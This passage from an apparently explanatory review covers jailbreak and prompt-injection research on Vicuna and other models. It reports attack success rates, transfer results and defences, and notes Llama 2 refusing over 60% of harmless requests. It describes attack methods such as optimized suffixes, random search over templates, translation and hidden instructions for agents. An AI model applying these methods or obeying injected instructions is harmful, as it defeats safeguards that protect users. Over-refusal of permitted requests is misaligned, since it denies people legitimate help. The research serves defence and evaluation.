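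Their attacks were prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. The target is an agent, a model that can take actions such as sending email. The attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads while working for someone else, and the attack counts as successful only if the agent carries them out. The table gives success rates in percent on 20 combinations of user task and hidden instruction, chosen because the attack had already worked on Qwen3-4B.

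| Target | Attack computed for one task | Attack computed for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 | under 2 |

The attacks kept much of their effectiveness on models in the Qwen family, even one nearly 60 times as large, but mostly failed on other models. This would be expected if transfer depends on similarity between models, but the low success rates on GPT-5 also reflect its general resistance to attacks. Hofer and colleagues also used a different method that could query GPT-5 directly, and that method succeeded in less than 5% of attempts.

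*JailBound* (2026) reports much higher figures for jailbreaks. Prompts computed on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on average 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 and 32.9% on GPT-5.1. The Vicuna models were among the easiest targets. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Hofer and colleagues, because getting a model to produce harmful text is different from making an agent take a particular action, and the search methods also differ. But the results of Hofer and colleagues are no reason to think that attacks in general have stopped transferring to closed models.

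### Closed models with open imitators

Keeping a model's weights private does not prevent others from making an open imitation. LMSYS made Vicuna from conversations that ChatGPT's users had chosen to publish. Angell and colleagues also found in experiments that the conversations need not contain anything harmful, so a model's answers can be useful to an attacker even if it refuses dangerous requests.

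Angell and colleagues conclude that safeguards trained into a model's weights will remain vulnerable to this kind of attack, however much developers strengthen them. That goes further than their evidence, which covers three pairs of open models. Llama 2 resisted suffixes from a model trained to imitate it, which suggests that better training can sometimes help.

They recommend that developers put more effort into safeguards outside the model, such as separate classifiers that check its inputs and outputs. This recommendation does not depend on the stronger claim. Developers can inspect and update a classifier without retraining the chatbot, and the chatbot's training no longer has to handle the whole trade-off between helpfulness and caution. Imitating the chatbot also doesn't give an attacker an imitation of the classifier.

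There is some evidence that outside checks work against suffixes. *Snare* (2026) compares defences against five automated attacks on three open models, including Vicuna-13B. With no defence, the attacks succeeded 53% of the time on average. Llama Guard, a model trained to recognize harmful text, cut this to about 25%, and two other guard models, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, cut it to 1% or less. The two more effective models were also slower. Llama Guard added about 0.4 seconds to each request, while WildGuard added a little over two seconds and GuardReasoner added 10 to 12.

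These tests do not establish how well a guard would resist someone trying to fool both it and the chatbot. Zou and colleagues were pessimistic about this in 2023, after noticing what looked like an input filter in Claude's chat interface. They wrote that such detectors had "universally failed" for image classifiers because attackers learned to defeat the detector as well. The word game they used on Claude 2 seemed to get past its filter. A guard with private weights is at least harder to attack this way than one that anybody can download.

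Transfer might also help defenders. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) examines whether jailbreaks written for large models also work on small ones. If they do, a company could run each incoming prompt through a small model first and look for signs of a jailbreak before passing the prompt to the main model.

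## What have later attack, defence and refusal studies learned from Vicuna?

After 2023, Vicuna remained a standard target for comparing new attacks and defences. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) created *JailbreakBench*, a public benchmark built around four models: Vicuna-13B v1.5, Llama-2-7B-Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They don't explain why they chose these four, but they ask anyone who submits a new attack to include Vicuna and Llama 2 "for direct comparison with previous attacks". They therefore seem to have chosen Vicuna mainly because earlier papers used it.

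### Four attacks on four models

The benchmark contains 100 harmful requests. Chao and colleagues wrote 55 of them and took 18 from AdvBench and the rest from HarmBench and a related competition. A judge model, Llama-3-70B, classifies each reply as a successful or failed attack.

The researchers tried four attacks, including GCG, PAIR and a handwritten jailbreak. They ran GCG separately for each request on the two open models, then reused the suffixes it found on Vicuna against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For PAIR, in which one language model writes and revises readable prompts, they allowed up to 90 prompts per request. The handwritten jailbreak was the most popular prompt on a website where people shared them.

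*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) describes the fourth attack. The attack puts the request into a handwritten template and adds a suffix. A program changes the suffix at random and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to agree, so it needs the model's token probabilities but no gradients.

The table gives success rates in percent.

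| Attack | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80 | 3 | 47 | 4 |
| PAIR | 69 | 0 | 71 | 34 |
| Handwritten prompt | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Template and random search | 89 | 90 | 93 | 78 |

All four attacks did well on Vicuna. The handwritten prompt did best, although it failed every time on the other three models. A high success rate on Vicuna is therefore weak evidence that an attack is strong. Llama 2 separated the methods much better, because random search succeeded on 90% of requests and no other attack succeeded on more than 3%.

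Attacks on Vicuna differed greatly in how many queries they needed. On average, random search needed 2 queries to the model, PAIR needed 34 and GCG about 256,000. The figure for random search doesn't include the work of preparing the template and a good starting suffix.

Llama 2 resisted attacks, but it also refused many harmless requests. Chao and colleagues wrote 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of them, and Vicuna refused 9%. Some of these requests are borderline, but a model that refuses most questions near a sensitive topic will resist many weak attacks just by being overcautious.

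### Defences tested on Vicuna

Chao and colleagues then tested five defences by replaying the attack prompts they had found on the undefended models:

- A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds very improbable.
- SmoothLLM makes ten copies of the prompt, changes 10% of the characters in each and goes with the majority of the replies.
- Erase-and-check deletes parts of the prompt and runs a safety classifier on what remains.
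- Synonym substitution replaces about 5% of the words.
- A dictionary filter removes anything that isn't an English word.

These are the success rates on Vicuna, in percent.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Handwritten prompt | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 69 | 90 | 89 |
| Perplexity filter | 3 | 69 | 90 | 88 |
| SmoothLLM | 4 | 55 | 73 | 68 |
| Dictionary filter | 18 | 61 | 89 | 91 |
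| Synonym substitution | 11 | 22 | 17 | 2 |
| Erase-and-check | 17 | 0 | 1 | 24 |

Every defence worked against GCG, whose suffixes look strange and are easy to disrupt. The perplexity filter had no effect on PAIR or the handwritten prompt, because both are ordinary prose. All of these figures overstate how well the defences work, since an attacker who knew which defence was in place could design a prompt to get around it.

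SmoothLLM's weak results may partly reflect Vicuna's training. Changing characters can break an attack, but the model still has to refuse the damaged prompt, and Vicuna often doesn't. On GPT-3.5, SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success from 71% to 5%, which seems to support this explanation. But PAIR's success on GPT-3.5 also fell to 17% with the perplexity filter, which should have let its readable prompts through, so something else had probably changed, perhaps the model itself. Chao and colleagues report that GCG's success on the GPT models dropped to about 5% after they released their attack prompts, probably because OpenAI had patched the models.

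Defences that read a model's internal signals have a related problem. In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reviewed guardrails, or safeguards outside the model. Some guardrails inspect prompts or replies, and others monitor the model's internal signals while it processes a prompt. Monitoring works only if these signals differ between harmful and harmless requests. The difference may be faint in a model with little safety training, and Wang and colleagues found that one defence of this kind was weaker on Vicuna. When Vicuna-13B had no guardrail, 89% of GCG attacks succeeded, and the average success rate across the attack methods they tried was 65%.

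### Refusal inside the model

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, looked at refusal inside Vicuna-7B and four other open models while developing a defence against transferred suffixes. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, its internal state. Wertheizer and colleagues recorded this state for 15 harmful requests, with and without a refusal written after them, and computed a "refusal direction":

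refusal direction = average state with refusal − average state without refusal

They then trained a small addition to each model's weights that moves the internal states for harmful requests towards refusal and away from those of a second, unrelated model. Other parts of the training keep the states for harmless requests nearly unchanged.

The change worked best halfway through the network. On Vicuna, no transferred attack succeeded when the researchers intervened there. When they intervened a quarter of the way through, up to 9% succeeded, depending on where the suffixes came from, and at five-eighths, up to 13% did. This fits earlier research, cited by Wertheizer and colleagues, that located refusal in the middle layers. The evidence from Vicuna alone is weak, because only about 5% of these attacks worked on the undefended model. Mistral-7B gives better evidence, because the defence cut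 the success rate of transferred attacks on that model from about 36% to 1%.

Attacks computed directly on the defended Vicuna still often worked. GCG's success rate fell from 86% to 54%, and for an attack that alters the model's embeddings, the rate fell only from 94% to 88%. The defended model's refusal rate on harmless requests also rose, by 6 percentage points on one test and 13 on another.

Wertheizer and colleagues also compared 20 models' internal states for the same harmful requests, measuring how closely each pair of models matched in which requests they represented as similar or different. On this measure, Vicuna had a correlation of 0.93 with Llama 2 and 0.10 with NeuralChat, a chatbot based on Mistral. Yet suffixes computed on Vicuna worked 1% of the time on Llama 2 and 82% of the time on NeuralChat. The target's own weakness mattered more here than its resemblance to Vicuna.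 At least 60% of the suffixes from every source model worked on NeuralChat, so it may have complied with many of the requests without any suffix.

Similarity did predict transfer among models of the same family, with a correlation of 0.91 on a related measure, but the correlation was −0.34 for pairs from different families. Wertheizer and colleagues left several models out of this calculation, including one whose results had weakened the link within families.

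### Is Vicuna too easy a target?

Some researchers think Vicuna is too weak to be worth testing. Andriushchenko and colleagues left Vicuna-13B out of their main evaluation because it was "not significantly safety-aligned" and had probably never been trained against even simple jailbreaks. They tested it separately only because it is widely used, and their handwritten template broke it on every request without the random search. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) also leaves Vicuna-13B out of its main results, on the grounds that a model without preference optimization offers "limited insight into alignment robustness". It excludes Llama-2-7B-Chat too, because that model is outdated and has weaker safety training than current open models.

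The objection is sound when the question is how strong an attack is, as the JailbreakBench results show.

Vicuna is more useful than Llama 2 for testing defences, because a defence can only lower a success rate that is above zero. PAIR never succeeded on Llama 2, so tests on that model can't show whether a defence stops PAIR. With the same defences on Vicuna, PAIR's success rate ranged from 0% to 69%.

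A fixed model also makes results repeatable. Anyone can download Vicuna v1.5 and rerun a test from 2024 on the same weights, whereas the GPT results in JailbreakBench were out of date within months.

Researchers were still using Vicuna in late 2026. *AnchorRep* used it in September, and in November *JailBound* included Vicuna-13B v1.5 and Vicuna-33B v1.3 alongside much newer models such as Qwen3.5. Including Vicuna allows comparison with older papers and shows how an attack performs on a poorly protected model.

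### Why one study found 98% and another under 1%

Results are hard to compare with those of older papers, even on the same model. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found a single suffix that made Vicuna-7B comply with 98 of 100 new requests. Wertheizer and colleagues also tried suffixes on requests other than the ones they were made for, but report a success rate below 1% on Vicuna-7B and call the model "immune" to such reuse.

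The main reason is probably how each group made its suffixes. Zou and colleagues searched for one suffix that worked on 25 requests at once, so the search favoured suffixes that would carry over to new requests. Wertheizer and colleagues used suffixes each fitted to a single request. They describe the procedure in detail for Mistral-7B, where they took 15 suffixes from five source models and tried them on 29 other requests. If they used the same 15 on Vicuna, many also had to transfer from a different model.

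The suffixes may also have been too weak to work on other requests. In another test with the same five source models, suffixes computed on Vicuna worked on Vicuna only 7% of the time, even on the requests they were made for. Yet when Wertheizer and colleagues attacked Vicuna directly with a different implementation of GCG, they succeeded on 86% of requests. Both implementations ran for 500 steps with 20-token suffixes, so neither setting can explain the gap.

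The two studies also counted successes differently. The 2023 method searches for refusal phrases and counts any reply without one as a success. Wertheizer and colleagues first discard garbled and repetitive replies, then look for signs of refusal or compliance, and send unclear cases to a judge model called WildGuard. In their own check on 500 labelled replies, this procedure caught 72% of the harmful ones. Using it instead of the 2023 method would lower the measured success rate, but not from 98% to under 1%.

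The repetitiveness of AdvBench, which made the 2023 test easier, and a possible difference in Vicuna versions could also matter.

Wertheizer and colleagues suggest that suffixes carry over between requests only when a model has had too little safety training. Vicuna is a poor example for that argument, because it had no preference optimization and is easy to jailbreak in other ways. The low figure is more likely due to the suffixes they used.

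### How the judge changes the result

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much such choices matter. They ran eight attacks on Vicuna-7B, Llama 2 and Qwen3-8B, using 50 AdvBench requests. They scored the replies in three ways, including a keyword check like the one from 2023 and a classifier trained on human preferences between answers.

The third was a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which decided whether the reply was a refusal and rated it from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it was. A refusal scores zero. For any other reply, the published scoring method gives:

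score = (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

A reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625, and any score above 0.5 counts as a success. The table gives some of the results for Vicuna-7B as percentages.

| What the model received | Keyword check | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 30 | 4 | 24 |
| GCG | 90 | 36 | 34 |
| PAIR | 96 | 44 | 34 |
| Request translated into a less common language | 100 | 80 | 6 |
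| Persuasive rewording | 92 | 18 | 100 |

GCG appears to raise Vicuna's compliance by 60 percentage points under the keyword check, but by only 10 under the Qwen3 judge. Translation got a perfect score under the keyword check and almost nothing under the judge. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's replies to the translated requests and found that 31 of the 50 selected replies just translated the request back into English. The keyword check counts such replies as successes because they contain no refusal phrase.

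No judge was consistently the strictest. The Qwen3 judge gave persuasive rewording a 100% success rate, higher than the keyword check did, but Qwen3 had also written those prompts, so it wasn't an independent judge. Nguyen and colleagues ran the full experiment only once, so small differences may be chance. Still, Vicuna had the highest average attack success rate of the three models under every scoring method, so the finding that it is easy to attack doesn't depend on the judge.

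The keyword check also did badly in JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 300 replies and compared six judges with the majority label. The keyword check matched that label 56% of the time and wrongly flagged 64% of the replies the experts considered safe. Llama-3-70B matched it 91% of the time, which is why the benchmark uses it. Of the 200 attack prompts in this comparison, 160 had been found on Vicuna, so the judge's accuracy on replies from other models is less certain.

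The number of attempts matters too, as it did for PaLM-2 in 2023. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts succeed at least once about 60% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues showed on Vicuna that the number and arrangement of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attack methods. Repeatedly rewriting a request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 replies, while a fictional framing succeeded on 32% with one reply. When both methods had five replies, and rewriting had one starting point instead of five, rewriting succeeded on 16% and the fictional framing on 66%.

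Even unmodified requests can succeed if repeated often enough. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 a hundred times, at a common default setting for randomness. The Qwen3 judge found at least one harmful reply for half of the requests, while one of the researchers, reading informally, put the figure at about 42%. The team recommends giving the unmodified request as many attempts as the attack being tested, so that readers can tell how much of the success comes from the attack and how much from repeated attempts.
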